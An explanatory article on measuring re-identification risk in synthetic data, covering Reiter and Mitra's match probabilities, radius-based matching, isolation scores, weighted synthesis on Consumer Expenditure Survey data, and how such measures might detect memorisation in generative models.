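# Can record-level identification probabilities from synthetic data release measure memorised individuals in generative models?

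## What are synthetic data, and how can they expose a real person?

Synthetic data are artificial records generated by a statistical model that has been fitted to real records. They keep the general patterns of the real records, such as how income rises with age, so researchers can work with them without seeing the real ones. The statistician Donald Rubin proposed the idea in 1993 so that survey agencies could publish data about people without publishing their actual answers. Hospitals, central banks and software companies have since adopted it, and the records can now be images or text as well as rows in a table.

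Synthetic records can reveal facts about real people because the model that generates them learned from real people's data. For one kind of synthetic file, agencies can estimate the probability that an intruder would identify each person's record. Whether the same calculation could detect that a modern generative model has memorised someone depends on whether each synthetic record still corresponds to a particular person.

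### Why agencies release synthetic files

Statistical agencies hold records that outsiders want to study but mostly cannot. *tidysynthesis* (2026), a paper on software for making synthetic data, cites research on income mobility between generations that required privileged access to hundreds of millions of American tax returns. The ordinary route is slow, and for some US federal data, Hu and Bowen (2023) note in *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection*, a researcher must be a citizen, submit a proposal, pass an extensive background check and then work inside a secure facility.

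Agencies used to deal with this by altering the real file slightly before publishing it. They capped the highest incomes, swapped values between records or added random noise. Reiter's *Synthetic Data* describes a case where none of these methods would work. The US Census Bureau's Longitudinal Business Database uses tax files to record the payroll and number of employees of every US business establishment with paid staff. The law forbids releasing any establishment's actual values, or even revealing that it filed taxes. Capping would have left most values exact, and enough swapping or noise to hide the large firms would have made the file useless for analysis. The Bureau and the tax authority would agree to a public version only if it was synthetic.

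### Partial and full synthesis

Synthetic data have two designs, both dating from 1993. Rubin proposed treating everyone a survey had not reached as missing data, filling in their answers from a model and publishing samples of the result, which gives a *fully synthetic* file (Drechsler and Haensch, 2024, *30 Years of Synthetic Data*). Roderick Little suggested keeping the people who were surveyed and replacing only the values that are sensitive or could identify them, which gives a *partially synthetic* file. The table shows four invented people under both designs, with age, district and yearly income in thousands.

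| Person (name never released) | Confidential file | Partially synthetic file | Fully synthetic file (row order means nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 34, Harbour, 41 | 34, Harbour, 46 | 58, Hill, 37 |
| Ben | 36, Harbour, 58 | 36, Harbour, 53 | 39, Harbour, 49 |
| Carla | 61, Hill, 39 | 61, Hill, 35 | 45, Hill, 88 |
| David | 47, Hill, 120 | 47, Hill, 97 | 33, Harbour, 42 |
| nobody | | | 52, Harbour, 61 |

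In the partially synthetic file, Anna's row is still hers, with her true age and district, and only her income comes from the model. In the fully synthetic file, no row belongs to Anna or any other real person. The record (33, Harbour, 42) happens to resemble her, and its position on David's line has no meaning. The model can generate any number of rows, and this file has five.

Some datasets are hard to classify as fully or partially synthetic. The Census Bureau's SIPP Synthetic Beta joins a household survey to tax and benefit records and replaces nearly all of its roughly 600 variables. *The Creation and Use of the SIPP Synthetic Beta* (2013) calls the file partially synthetic, while *The Creation and Use of the SIPP Synthetic Beta v7.0*, which covers a later release, calls it fully synthetic. Yet the Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* page describes a process that changes "the record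 of each individual", and reports that staff found the probability of linking a record to an actual person negligible. Hu and Bowen observe that people now often say "fully synthetic" when an agency has replaced every variable using much the same process as partial synthesis. Whether records correspond to real people matters more here than the label, so "fully synthetic" will mean that the records come entirely from a model and that none of them corresponds to a particular real person.

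### Generative models and memorisation

A generative model is any model from which one can draw new records that resemble the ones it was fitted to. If incomes follow a bell curve, the model can be as simple as a bell curve with their mean and variance, from which one draws random numbers. For several variables, agencies often build a chain: draw an age, then a district given the age, then an income given both. The model is then f(x₁) · f(x₂ | x₁) · f(x₃ | x₁, x₂), and so on. Reiter reports that the synthetic business database was built this way.

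Neural networks can produce the whole record at once. In a generative adversarial network, one network turns random noise into records while a second learns to tell those records from real ones. The first network trains until the second can no longer reliably tell them apart. Large language models and image generators are also generative models. A single output of any generative model, such as a table row or a picture, is a *generated record*.

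The real records used to fit the model are its *training records*. Auditors often set aside some of the real data before fitting, and these are the *holdout records*. Suppose that Emil, who is 35, lives in Harbour and earns 43, answered the same survey as Anna, but the agency held out his record. The model was fitted without it, so any synthetic records close to his appear because people like him are common.

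Defining *memorisation* requires that comparison. A model has memorised, or copied, a training record if it produces outputs near that record more often than they would occur in the underlying population. A single generated record close to Anna is weak evidence of memorisation, since any good model of Harbour will produce thirty-somethings on about 40,000 a year. If generated records are denser than expected from the population around Anna and the model's other training records, but not around Emil and the other holdout records, the excess comes from the training file.

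Synthetic data can expose real people even when no record is genuine. *What is Synthetic Data?*, an explanatory essay, gives the example of a file whose maker adds ten years to every real person's age, a change anyone can undo. Snoke (2026), in *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?*, recalls that practitioners long relied largely on the records being "fake", and that the risk became apparent only with deep learning models large enough to overfit. However, a synthesiser can copy real records without using a neural network. Drechsler and Haensch describe one made of decision trees that predicts each variable from all the others. In a file with many categories, the other variables may completely determine the value being predicted, and the trees can then reproduce most of the original rows.

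Reiter gives a smaller example that can be checked by hand. A confidential file has four yes-or-no variables, so there are 16 possible combinations, and exactly one person has the combination (0, 0, 0, 0). The agency draws synthetic records from the 16 combinations in proportion to how often each occurs in the real file. A combination that nobody has is never drawn, so if (0, 0, 0, 0) appears in the synthetic file, an attacker can be certain that a real person has those values, even though every synthetic record is a random draw.

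Exposure is harder to see in images. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) notes that a generator may reproduce a training scan outright or only preserve sensitive patterns from it, and that the leak may go unnoticed in ordinary use until someone mounts an attack. In *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026) rate the disclosure risk of AI-generated data as very high and say it is often unclear how to protect either the model or its output.

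### Three kinds of disclosure

*Identity disclosure* happens when an intruder correctly decides that a record belongs to a particular person. Suppose he knows that Anna is 34 and lives in Harbour. He searches the partially synthetic file and finds only one record that fits, which is hers. Reiter and Mitra (2009), in *Estimating Risks of Identification Disclosure in Partially Synthetic Data*, built their method for this situation because, as they note, the original records are still on the file. If two records had fitted, including hers, he would have had to guess, with a one-half chance of being right.

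The search has no right answer on a fully synthetic file. Hu and Bowen write that identity disclosure is not possible in such a file. Drechsler and Haensch call measuring it "not meaningful", and Snoke takes the same view.

*Attribute disclosure* happens when the intruder learns something about Anna that he did not know, such as her income, even if he never finds her record. If every synthetic record of a woman her age in Harbour shows an income near 41, he can guess 41 for Anna and be right. He could guess Emil's income nearly as well from the same file, even though Emil's answers never went into it. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a panel of privacy experts agreed that a good guess about a person in the data is a disclosure only to the extent that including that person made the guess better. Any accuracy the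 guess would have had without that person's data comes from general patterns, which research is meant to find.

*Membership disclosure* happens when an intruder learns that Anna was in the data. A *membership inference attack* is a procedure that guesses whether a given record was in the data. The usual example is a file of people with HIV, where learning that Anna is in the file reveals her diagnosis. Pilgram and colleagues point out that the usual way of measuring membership disclosure risk does not match this example, because researchers draw their test targets from the same population as the training records, and an attacker choosing among people with HIV already knows the diagnosis. They instead give the example of a vaccine trial open to the general public, where an opponent of vaccination could learn from Anna's membership that she is in favour of it.

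How often an attacker is right when declaring someone a member of the training data depends heavily on the population the targets come from. In a simulation based on figures from Ottawa, Pilgram and colleagues trained a generator on 1,000 of the city's 2,172 young people with HIV. The attacker was right far less often when the targets came from all 322,835 young people in the city than when they came only from those with HIV. Much of this difference arises because members make up a smaller share of the larger population. An attacker who declares every target a member, without looking at the synthetic data, is right about 46 per cent of the time in the smaller population and 0.3 per cent in the larger one.

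Revealing membership is also sometimes harmless. Reiter doubts that anyone is worse off because a stranger knows they answered the Census Bureau's general household survey. But revealing that someone was in a survey of prison inmates, an example Drechsler and Haensch mention, could harm them because it shows they were in prison.

Membership inference is also distinct from memorisation. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), a paper on language models, distinguishes a model that reproduces training text from one that only reveals it was trained on that text. An attacker may detect that Anna was in a model's training data even if the model never produces a near-copy of her record. A model may also produce a sentence that appears word for word in someone's private file because the sentence is common elsewhere.

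### Distance, neighbours and balls

We need a measure of distance to say how near a generated record is to Anna. If we use only age and income, Anna is the point (34, 41) on a graph. The straight-line distance between two records is the square root of (difference in age)² + (difference in income)². The distance from Anna to the generated record (33, 42) is √(1 + 1), about 1.4, and to (39, 49) it is √(25 + 64), about 9.4. The other three generated records are more than 24 away, so (33, 42) is Anna's *nearest neighbour* in the fully synthetic file.

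The *ball of radius r* around Anna contains every point within distance r of her. With two variables, it is a disc. A ball of radius 2 contains one of the five generated records, and a ball of radius 10 contains two. If we set a separate range for each variable instead, the ball becomes a box. A box extending five years of age and 5,000 of income either side of Anna contains only the record (33, 42).

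The distance between two records depends on the units of each variable. If income is in single units of currency instead of thousands, a year of age counts for no more than one unit of income, so age barely affects the distance. The record (39, 49), which was close to Anna when income was in thousands, is now about 8,000 away, while the 58-year-old on 37,000 is only about 4,000 away. Analysts therefore rescale the variables first, and the choice of scale is partly a judgement about what it means for two people to be alike. That judgement is harder for an image or a text, because someone must first turn the item into a list of numbers.

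### A guarantee about the procedure

Differential privacy does not use distances. It requires that adding or removing any one person's record can raise or lower the probability of any given result of the training procedure by at most a fixed factor, e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. A common variant also allows a small extra probability δ. The guarantee covers every file the training procedure might produce, but does not measure any particular file.

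*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide from researchers mostly at Google, therefore still recommends testing for memorisation in practice, especially at the larger values of ε that practitioners commonly use. Pilgram and colleagues' panel went further and agreed that ε does not adequately measure disclosure unless it is close to zero. Plenty of synthetic data also come with no differential privacy guarantee, and NIST, the US standards institute, warns that many techniques for producing synthetic data satisfy no privacy property at all.

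An auditor therefore needs a measure that can be computed from the records themselves, one person at a time. Reiter and Mitra's method provides one for partially synthetic files, but Reiter writes that it does not apply to fully synthetic ones. The method was designed for files that still contain real people, whereas the records generated by the models to be audited belong to nobody. Still, if a model has memorised Anna, it will output a record with her age, district and income, and it is not obvious that she should care whether an agency left the record there or a model reproduced it. Can the method be made to work on these models?

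## How does the original method compute a person's identification probability?

For each person on a partially synthetic file, Reiter and Mitra calculate how likely an intruder is to pick the right row. This probability depends on what the intruder knows, so the agency first decides which variables he could have found in outside databases. It then assumes that his information is accurate. Real intruders will have some facts wrong, but the assumption simplifies the calculation and gives an upper limit on the probabilities. Hu (2018), in *Bayesian Estimation of Attribute and Identification Disclosure Risks in Synthetic Data*, warns that the choice of known variables can be arbitrary and that the results can be very sensitive to it. Hu knew of no study that had measured this sensitivity.

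### Finding the matches

The intruder can use any variable the agency left alone to rule people out. Suppose he is looking for a married woman of 37. If the file shows everyone's true sex, every man has zero probability of being her. If the file gives ages in five-year bands, everyone outside the 35 to 39 band also has zero probability.

Synthesised variables are harder, because the file no longer shows the values he would like to match on. If he had the originals, he would throw the synthetic values away. Since he does not, he averages over what the originals might have been:

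Pr(J = j | t, Z, M, R) = ∫ Pr(J = j | t, Z, Y, M, R) · Pr(Y | t, Z, M, R) dY

Here J = j means that row j belongs to the target, t is what the intruder knows, Z is the released data, and Y stands for the original values behind the synthetic ones. M and R are whatever the agency has published about its model and about how it chose the records to synthesise. In practice, one simulates a plausible Y, counts the rows that fit t and splits the probability equally among them, then averages over many repetitions. An intruder who knows nothing about the model can more crudely treat each released synthetic file as one guess at the original. With a single file, this means counting the rows that match.

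If the intruder knows that his target is on the file and n rows fit the target, each of those rows gets a probability of 1/n. If he is unsure, he divides by the number of people in the population who fit. With two fitting rows on the file and eight such people in the population, each row gets 1/8, and the remaining 6/8 is the probability that the target is not on the file. Reiter and Mitra think it may be prudent to assume that the intruder knows the target is on the file, since a neighbour may have seen the interviewer at the door. If no row fits, the intruder instead uses all the rows that match the target on the unsynthesised variables.

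### From one person to the whole file

Later applications mostly reduce this to two numbers per person, which Hu sets out. Let c be the number of records that tie for the highest probability of matching a given target, and let T be 1 if the target's own record is among them and 0 otherwise. The *match probability* is T/c, the chance that a random guess among the c candidates is right. The intruder can count c, but only the agency can determine T, because it knows which person each row came from, which nobody knows for the output of a generative model.

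Three summaries of the whole file follow from c and T. Suppose the search for Anna finds only her own record, and the search for Ben finds two records, including his. The search for Carla finds only David's record, and the search for David finds three records, none of them his.

The *expected match risk* is the sum of T/c over all targets, which is the number of people the intruder should expect to identify if he guesses every time. Here it is 1 + 1/2 + 0 + 0 = 1.5. The *true match rate* is the share of targets for whom he finds a single match that is correct, here one in four. The *false match rate* is the share of single matches that are wrong, here one in two. A low false match rate is bad for the agency because an intruder who finds a single match can trust it.

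Reiter and Mitra themselves counted the true matches rather than giving a rate. In place of a false match rate, they reported a *perceived match risk*, the number of targets for whom some record's probability exceeded a threshold, which they set at 0.20.

They tried the method on a 1987 survey of 2,562 young people in American juvenile institutions. The intruder knew each youth's institution (one of 46), race and ethnicity, and the agency replaced every value of institution and race. When the agency released two synthetic files without describing the model, the expected match risk was 17.8 youths. The risk was 24.1 with ten files, and 48.2 when the agency published the model and all its parameter estimates, which is still under 2 per cent of the sample.

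The perceived risk fell as the agency released more files, even though the number of correct matches rose. With two files and no details of the model, 143 youths had a candidate above the threshold, but the intruder would have found only 3 correct single matches. With ten files, only 12 youths had a candidate above the threshold, but he would have found 24 correct single matches. An agency that looked only at the intruder's confidence would therefore have misjudged the danger. Rarity in the real data was also a poor guide to risk. Of the 48 true matches under full publication, only 5 were youths with a unique combination of institution, race and ethnicity.

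### Matching on income

Exact matching suits those three variables because they are all categorical, but it fails for a quantity such as income. Anna's true income is 41 and her synthetic income is 46, so an intruder who accepts only 41 will miss her and probably everyone else. Reiter and Mitra suggested accepting any record within some distance of the value the intruder knows, but they did not specify the distance. Nine years later, Hu still listed the choice of distance as a topic for future research.

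Hornby and Hu (2020), in *Identification Risks Evaluation of Partially Synthetic Data with the IdentificationRiskCalculation R Package*, turned the suggestion into a formula for any number of continuous variables. They put a range of radius r around the target's true value x. Then c is the number of records that share the target's known values and whose synthetic value x* satisfies

x − r ≤ x* ≤ x + r.

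T is 1 if the target's own synthetic value falls in the range, and the match probability is T/c as before. They recommend setting r as a percentage of x, so that the range widens with x.

Suppose the intruder knows that Anna is in her thirties, lives in Harbour and earns 41. Two rows in the partially synthetic file, hers and Ben's, match the first two facts. With r = 20 per cent, the income range is 32.8 to 49.2. Anna's synthetic income of 46 falls within it and Ben's 53 does not, so c = 1 and T = 1. The intruder therefore identifies her with certainty, even though the agency changed the only sensitive value in her row.

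Hornby and Hu illustrate several cases with data from a household spending survey. In the first, five synthetic incomes fall in the range, including the target's, which gives a probability of 1/5. In the second, four fall in the range but the target's is outside it, which gives 0/4, or zero. When income and expenditure are both synthesised, the two ranges form a box. If the box contains four records, including the target's, the probability is 1/4. In another case, the target's synthetic income is in range but its expenditure is not, so the three records in the box all belong to other people and the probability is 0/3.

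If the agency also synthesises housing tenure, the intruder has one more variable to match on. Hornby and Hu take the 1/4 case and suppose that one of the other three records now has the wrong tenure. The target's own record still matches, so its probability rises to 1/3. Synthesising another variable can therefore raise the risk for a person whose own record still matches. It usually lowers the total for the file, though, because more people's own records stop matching.

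Other measures have since replaced exact matching with matching within a tolerance. *SynQP* (2026) does this for a different identity-risk formula, on the grounds that models produce small numerical variations, so exact matching may understate the risk. Its indicator tests whether a real record matches at least one record in the synthetic data, which is a weaker condition than matching the person's own.

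A result from a single synthetic file also depends partly on chance. Hornby and Hu repeated the synthesis of income 1,000 times. Their estimates of the risk ranged from 0.0076 to 0.0126 when each was based on one file, and from 0.0090 to 0.0108 when each was averaged over 20 files.

### The isolation score

Hu, Savitsky and Williams (2021), in *Risk-Efficient Bayesian Data Synthesis for Privacy Protection*, start from the same intruder and the same ball, but compute something else. They take the group of records that share the target's known values, which they call a pattern, and ask what share of the group lies outside the ball:

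isolation score = (records in the group outside the ball ÷ records in the group) × T

The method is based on the idea that a person with few neighbours is easy to pick out. In an earlier version of the work, *Bayesian Pseudo Posterior Synthesis for Data Privacy Protection*, Hu and Savitsky (2019) note that identification risk and attribute risk therefore move in opposite directions. If many synthetic incomes lie close to Betty's true income, an intruder can easily guess what she earns but will struggle to tell which row is hers.

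Betty is the target in Hu and colleagues' worked example, and 13 records share her pattern. The table shows both formulas applied to their three cases.

| Records in Betty's ball | Is her own record inside? | Match probability T/c | Isolation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 13 | yes | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 10/13 ≈ 0.77 |
| 8 of 13 | yes | 1/8 ≈ 0.13 | 5/13 ≈ 0.38 |
| 3 of 13 | no | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas rank the three cases in the same order, and both give zero when Betty's synthetic income falls outside the ball. But only the first gives the probability that a guess succeeds. Hu and colleagues describe an intruder who picks at random among the records close to Betty's true income. With three such records, the intruder has a one in three chance of being right. The second formula gives 10/13, which is the probability that a record drawn at random from the whole group lies outside the ball and therefore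 isn't Betty's.

Exactly one of the three records in the ball is Betty's, so the probabilities that each of them is hers must sum to 1. They do if each probability is 1/3, but they would sum to about 2.3 if each were 10/13. If all 13 records were in the ball, the isolation score would be zero, even though a random guess would still pick Betty's record one time in 13.

The difference matters most when comparing people from groups of different sizes. If a man's ball contains 10 of the 200 records in his group, including his own, his isolation score is 190/200 = 0.95. That is well above Betty's 0.77, but the intruder would have a one in ten chance of finding him. An agency that ranked its records by isolation score would protect him first, even though Betty is easier to find. The score is perhaps better read as a measure of how unusual someone's value is within their group, which is enough for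 Hu and colleagues' main use of it.

### Scoring the real file and fitting with weights

That use begins before any synthetic data exist. The agency applies the formula to the confidential file, counting real records around each real record. A person's true income always lies in the ball around itself, so T is always 1 and drops out:

score on the real file = (real records in the group outside the ball ÷ real records in the group)

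The agency then gives each record a weight α equal to 1 minus its score, so a record that scores 0.7 has a weight of 0.3. This weight is the share of the group, including the target, whose real incomes are close to the target's.

Fitting a model ordinarily means looking for parameters θ that make the real records probable, and every record counts equally. Hu and colleagues use a Bayesian model, which combines the records with a prior, meaning what the model assumes about θ before it sees any data. They raise each record's contribution to the power of its weight:

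p(θ | data) ∝ p(y₁ | θ)^α₁ · p(y₂ | θ)^α₂ · … · p(yₙ | θ)^αₙ · p(θ)

A record with weight 1 counts in full, one with weight 0.3 counts three tenths as much, and one with weight 0 has no influence. The model therefore learns little from isolated people, and its behaviour in their part of the distribution depends mostly on the prior and the more ordinary records. The agency draws its synthetic files from this distorted model and scores them with the first version of the formula, which includes T.

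### The Consumer Expenditure Survey

Hu and colleagues tested the weights on data from the Consumer Expenditure Surveys, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' surveys of household income and spending. The sample had 6,208 units, mostly households, from the first quarter of 2017. They synthesised only family income, which ranged from a loss of about $7,000 to about $1.8 million. They assumed the intruder knew each unit's true income and the gender, age band and region of the person who represents it. Gender, age band and region together give 40 combinations. The radius was 20 per cent of the true income, which the survey's staff considered a reasonable definition of "close". Each score is an average over 20 synthetic files.

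They compared an ordinary synthesiser, the weighted one, and topcoding, the Bureau's existing practice of capping high incomes. The table groups the ten units with the highest scores in the real file.

| True income | Units | Real file | Topcoded file | Ordinary synthesis | Weighted synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $50,000 | 6 | 0.991 to 0.994 | 0.958 to 0.993 | 0 to 0.147 | 0 to 0.050 |
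| Above $100,000 | 4 | 0.991 to 0.994 | 0 | 0 to 0.100 | 0 |

A score of 0.994 means that only about one in 180 comparable units, counting the unit itself, had an income within 20 per cent of the target's. Six of the ten were people with low incomes, and topcoding gave them almost no protection because it alters only roughly the top 6 per cent of the file. They probably scored so high partly because the radius is a percentage of income. The ball is $800 wide for an income of $2,000 a year and $80,000 wide for an income of $200,000, so a low income can look isolated even when many people are within a few thousand dollars of it.

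A small average for ordinary synthesis can also include high scores in individual files. One of the high earners averaged 0.0995 over the 20 files, for a total of 1.99. No file can score above 1, so at least two must have contributed. Probably the synthetic income was close to the true one in two files, which scored about 0.995 each, and missed in the other 18. The average is a fair measure of the risk before release, but if the agency published one of those two files, the household's identification probability would be about 0.995.

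Weighting lowered the scores overall but raised them for some units. Suppose David earns 120 and has two neighbours in his group, on 130 and 140. With a radius of 20 per cent, his ball runs from 96 to 144 and includes both of them. The weighted model, having learned little from high earners, may give the two neighbours synthetic incomes of 60. If David's own synthetic income is 110, he is now alone in his ball. Hu and colleagues call this "whack-a-mole" because lowering the risk of the most exposed records removes neighbours that protected moderately exposed ones. In their data, the scores of some units at moderate risk under ordinary synthesis rose by 0.25, and some ended above 0.5, which would block the release at an agency with a limit of 0.5.

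Their remedy makes each person's weight depend on the other people in the group. For each pair of people, they compute the share of real records that lie outside both balls. A person's weight is 1 minus the average of these shares over all partners. Any record outside both balls is also outside each one, so the share for a pair can't exceed the share for either person alone, and no weight goes down. The model therefore pulls isolated records in less sharply, and they continue to cover their neighbours. The average score hardly changed, but fewer units exceeded 0.5. Adding triples and quadruples of people improved the results little further.

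The pairwise weights also distorted the data less than the single weights did. The largest gap between the real and synthetic cumulative distributions of income was 0.015 for ordinary synthesis, 0.036 with pairwise weights and 0.076 with single weights. The 90th percentile of income was about $153,900 in the real file, $152,600 under ordinary synthesis and $134,600 with single weights. Hu and colleagues recommended the pairwise version to the Bureau, although it reduced the whack-a-mole effect and did not remove it.

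### Choosing the radius

Every figure in this method depends on r. For example, an intruder might know that Anna and Ben are both in their thirties and live in Harbour, and that Anna earns 41 and Ben earns 58. In the synthetic data, Anna's income is 46 and Ben's is 53.

| Radius | Range around Anna | Anna's T/c | Range around Ben | Ben's T/c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39.0 to 43.1 | 0 | 55.1 to 60.9 | 0 | 0 |
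| 10% | 36.9 to 45.1 | 0 | 52.2 to 63.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 32.8 to 49.2 | 1 | 46.4 to 69.6 | 1 | 2 |
| 30% | 28.7 to 53.3 | 1/2 | 40.6 to 75.4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The total is highest at an intermediate range width, because a narrow range misses the target's own record, making T 0, while a wide range includes other people, increasing c. When the range is empty, Hornby and Hu's formula would divide by zero, so the table lists the probability as zero.

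Hornby and Hu found the same pattern in real data, using another quarter of the Consumer Expenditure Surveys and radii of 1, 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent. When income was the only continuous variable they synthesised, the expected match risk peaked at a radius of 2.5 per cent, whether or not they also synthesised tenure. When they added expenditure, the peak moved to 10 per cent. A record then had to fall within both the income and expenditure ranges, so the ranges had to be wider to include the target's own record. This problem becomes severe with many more variables.

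They advise agencies to find the radius that gives the highest risk in each application and to report that maximum, since a file that is acceptable at its worst radius is acceptable at all the others. Reporting the maximum also lets agencies compare files. When each file was measured at its own highest-risk radius, synthesising expenditure as well as income lowered the risk much more than synthesising tenure as well as income, and once expenditure was synthesised, adding tenure made little difference.

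The advice is sound for the file as a whole, but the radius that gives the highest total may not be the one at which a particular person is most exposed. At 10 per cent, Ben's probability is already 1 while Anna's is still 0, and in a larger file some people will be most exposed at a radius where the total is low. An agency concerned about particular people would have to find each person's maximum separately. Hornby and Hu also used the same percentage for income and expenditure, and they suggest that agencies try different combinations.

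Hu and colleagues treat the radius more as a matter of policy. They say an agency with little tolerance for risk will choose a smaller r, because that makes every record look more isolated. This is right for the real file, where T is always 1 and shrinking the ball can only raise the score. It can fail on a synthetic file because, as they acknowledge, T is more likely to flip to 0 as the ball shrinks. In Hornby and Hu's data, the smallest radius was never the most cautious choice. In a simulation with 1,000 records, Hu and colleagues found similar average scores at radii of 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent, with somewhat higher scores at the smaller radii, and the whack-a-mole effect appeared at 15 per cent.

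The fall after the peak can show that the model has learned something about Anna that the intruder doesn't know. Suppose it had learned nothing more than the intruder knows. Her synthetic income would then be no more likely to land in her ball than that of anyone else in her group of n people. By symmetry, her expected match probability would be the chance that at least one of the n synthetic incomes lands there, divided by n. This rises towards 1/n as the radius grows and never falls. So if her average match probability over many synthetic files rises well above 1/n and then falls, her own synthetic income must tend to land closer to her true income than other people's synthetic incomes do. This can happen without any copying. If the model uses her education and the intruder doesn't know it, the model will tend to give her an income typical of people with her education, which is probably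 close to what she earns.

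## What replaces the known link between a synthetic record and a person?

The match probability T/c assumes that one of the released rows belongs to the target, which is not true for most generative models. Three parts of the calculation depend on this assumption, and each fails differently.

### What happens to each part of the formula

T records whether the target's own record is among the matches, so T is undefined rather than 0 if she has no record of her own. *Evaluating Identity Disclosure Risk in Fully Synthetic Health Data* (El Emam, Mosquera and Bass, 2020) gives the example of a synthetic record for a Hispanic person that matches several Hispanic people in the real sample. An intruder can pick one at random, but "there is no correct selection here".

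An auditor could assign everyone the same value of T. A value of 0 gives every model a perfect result, even one that outputs its training file word for word. A value of 1 leaves only 1/c, which rewards copying.

The known pattern is also lost, because the output contains no true values that an agency left unchanged. If the user can tell the model what to generate, that instruction can serve a similar purpose. *Relational Data Synthesis using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested networks that generate a record from a label and random noise. An auditor could ask such a model for people in their thirties in Harbour and look only at those outputs, and could use a prompt in the same way with a language or image model. However, a label does not tie the outputs to a fixed set of people. If Anna and Ben are the only people in their thirties in Harbour, the partially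 synthetic file has two such rows, one of which is Anna's, whereas the model will generate as many as the auditor requests.

The count c also depends on how many outputs the auditor draws. Fan and colleagues used the same generator to draw tables from half to twice the size of the original, and found that the larger ones were only slightly better for training classifiers, since the extra rows came from the same parameters. But extra rows lower 1/c a great deal. If 40 of 1,000 outputs fall in Anna's ball, 1/c is 1/40. If the auditor draws 10,000 outputs, about 400 will fall there and 1/c drops to 1/400, so the same model looks ten times safer. The isolation score avoids this because it is a share, and about 96 per cent of the outputs lie outside the ball in both cases.

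A score based on whether at least one output matches Anna moves in the opposite direction, rising as the number of outputs grows. If each output has a one in 1,000 chance of matching her, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent with 1,000 outputs and 99.995 per cent with 10,000. An auditor therefore has to use the share of outputs that match or fix the number of outputs in advance. Pilgram and colleagues' panel also recommended reporting results both for single files and across several files from the same model, because deciding whether to release one file is different from judging the model that generated it.

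### Generators that keep the link

Some generators do build each output from one particular person. Lautraite, Allard and colleagues (2026), in *Neighborhood Watch*, call this family seeded local combination. The generator takes a real record as its seed, finds the k real records most like it, and blends them. The simplest member, SMOTE, picks one of those neighbours and places the output at a random point on the line between the two:

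output = seed + λ · (neighbour − seed), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1.

Avatar, the basis of a commercial product that hospitals and government agencies use, takes a randomly weighted average of the k neighbours in a compressed version of the data. Simulant builds the output record one variable at a time from different neighbours and adds a little noise.

If each real record serves as the seed once, each output is linked to one person and T has a value again. Avatar's developers measure the risk with two metrics. *Local cloaking* is the number of other people's avatars that lie closer to a person's real record than that person's own avatar does. The *hidden rate* is the share of people whose nearest avatar is not their own.

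Local cloaking is the match probability in another form. If the ball around Anna is just wide enough to reach her own avatar, T is 1 and c is her local cloaking plus one, so her match probability is 1/(local cloaking + 1). This is the highest value she can have at any radius, because a smaller ball gives zero and a larger one can only add other people's avatars. Local cloaking therefore uses the radius that maximises each person's match probability, which a single radius for the whole file could not do.

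Lautraite and colleagues show that the hidden rates are a poor guide, even though they look reassuring. The table gives their results for Avatar with k = 10.

| Dataset | Records | Hidden rate | Avatars linked correctly by nearest real record | Avatars linked correctly by their attack | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 449 | 97.6% | 0.5% | 10.2% | about 0.2% |
| Patients with HIV | 2,139 | 86.9% | 4.2% | 29.2% | about 0.05% |
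| California housing | 20,640 | 91.9% | 6.4% | 21.5% | about 0.005% |

Their attack runs the generator 200 times on the real file and records where each person's avatars fall. It then fits a bell-shaped distribution to each person's avatars and assigns a released avatar to the person whose distribution makes it most probable. This can be more accurate than choosing the nearest real record, because avatars scatter differently from person to person. An avatar may lie nearest to Carla's record but be more likely to come from Ben if his avatars spread widely in that direction. On the HIV data, 54 per cent of the links were correct among the tenth made with the highest confidence.

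The attacker in this test holds the entire original file and knows the generator's settings. Lautraite and colleagues concede that this is hardly realistic and offer the attack as a benchmark. The benchmark suits an audit because an auditor does have all of that information. The result also fits Reiter and Mitra's finding in the youth survey that publishing the synthesis model sharply raised the number of people an intruder could expect to identify. So the original method applies to seeded generators with almost no changes, but a count based only on distance understates what an intruder who knows the generator can do.

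### Three directions of counting

Most generative models do not build each synthetic record from a known seed record, so the auditor has only the training records, the generated records and perhaps some other real records. The auditor can count neighbours among these sets in three directions.

**Generated records around a real one.** This is the direction of T/c, and it shows how much of its output a model places near a given person. Quick, Holan and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Marked Point Process Modeling for Generating Fully Synthetic Public Use Data*, use it without needing T. Their data are 6,294 deaths in Durham, North Carolina, with each person's home location, age, race, sex, education and cause of death. For an intruder who knows where someone lived, they compute

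(synthetic people nearby with similar attributes ÷ synthetic people nearby),

where "nearby" means within about a quarter of a mile and "similar" means in the same categories and within five years of age. A second ratio swaps the two conditions, for an intruder who knows the attributes and wants the address. Both are shares, so they do not shrink or grow merely because the file is longer, although they are undefined for an isolated person with no synthetic neighbours at all.

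Everyone in Durham scored below 0.20 on both ratios. Many of the highest-scoring people came from the most common groups, and Quick and colleagues suggest that some of them may have lived in homes for the elderly, among people of similar age and background. A high score in such a home probably reflects how similar the residents were. The ratio measures how well an intruder could guess, but it would be just as high for a resident whose record was not in the model's training data.

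To compute their weights, Hu and colleagues count the real records around each real record. The count shows how unusual a person is and therefore how much a copy of their record would expose them. It doesn't involve the model's output, so it can't show whether the model has produced a copy.

Fan and colleagues' *hitting rate* measures the proportion of real records that are close to a generated one. They sample 5,000 generated records and find the proportion of training records similar to each. Two records are similar if all their categories agree and each numerical value differs by no more than a thirtieth of that variable's range. The numerical values of similar records therefore lie in a box around the generated record, with each side's length set by the range of its variable.

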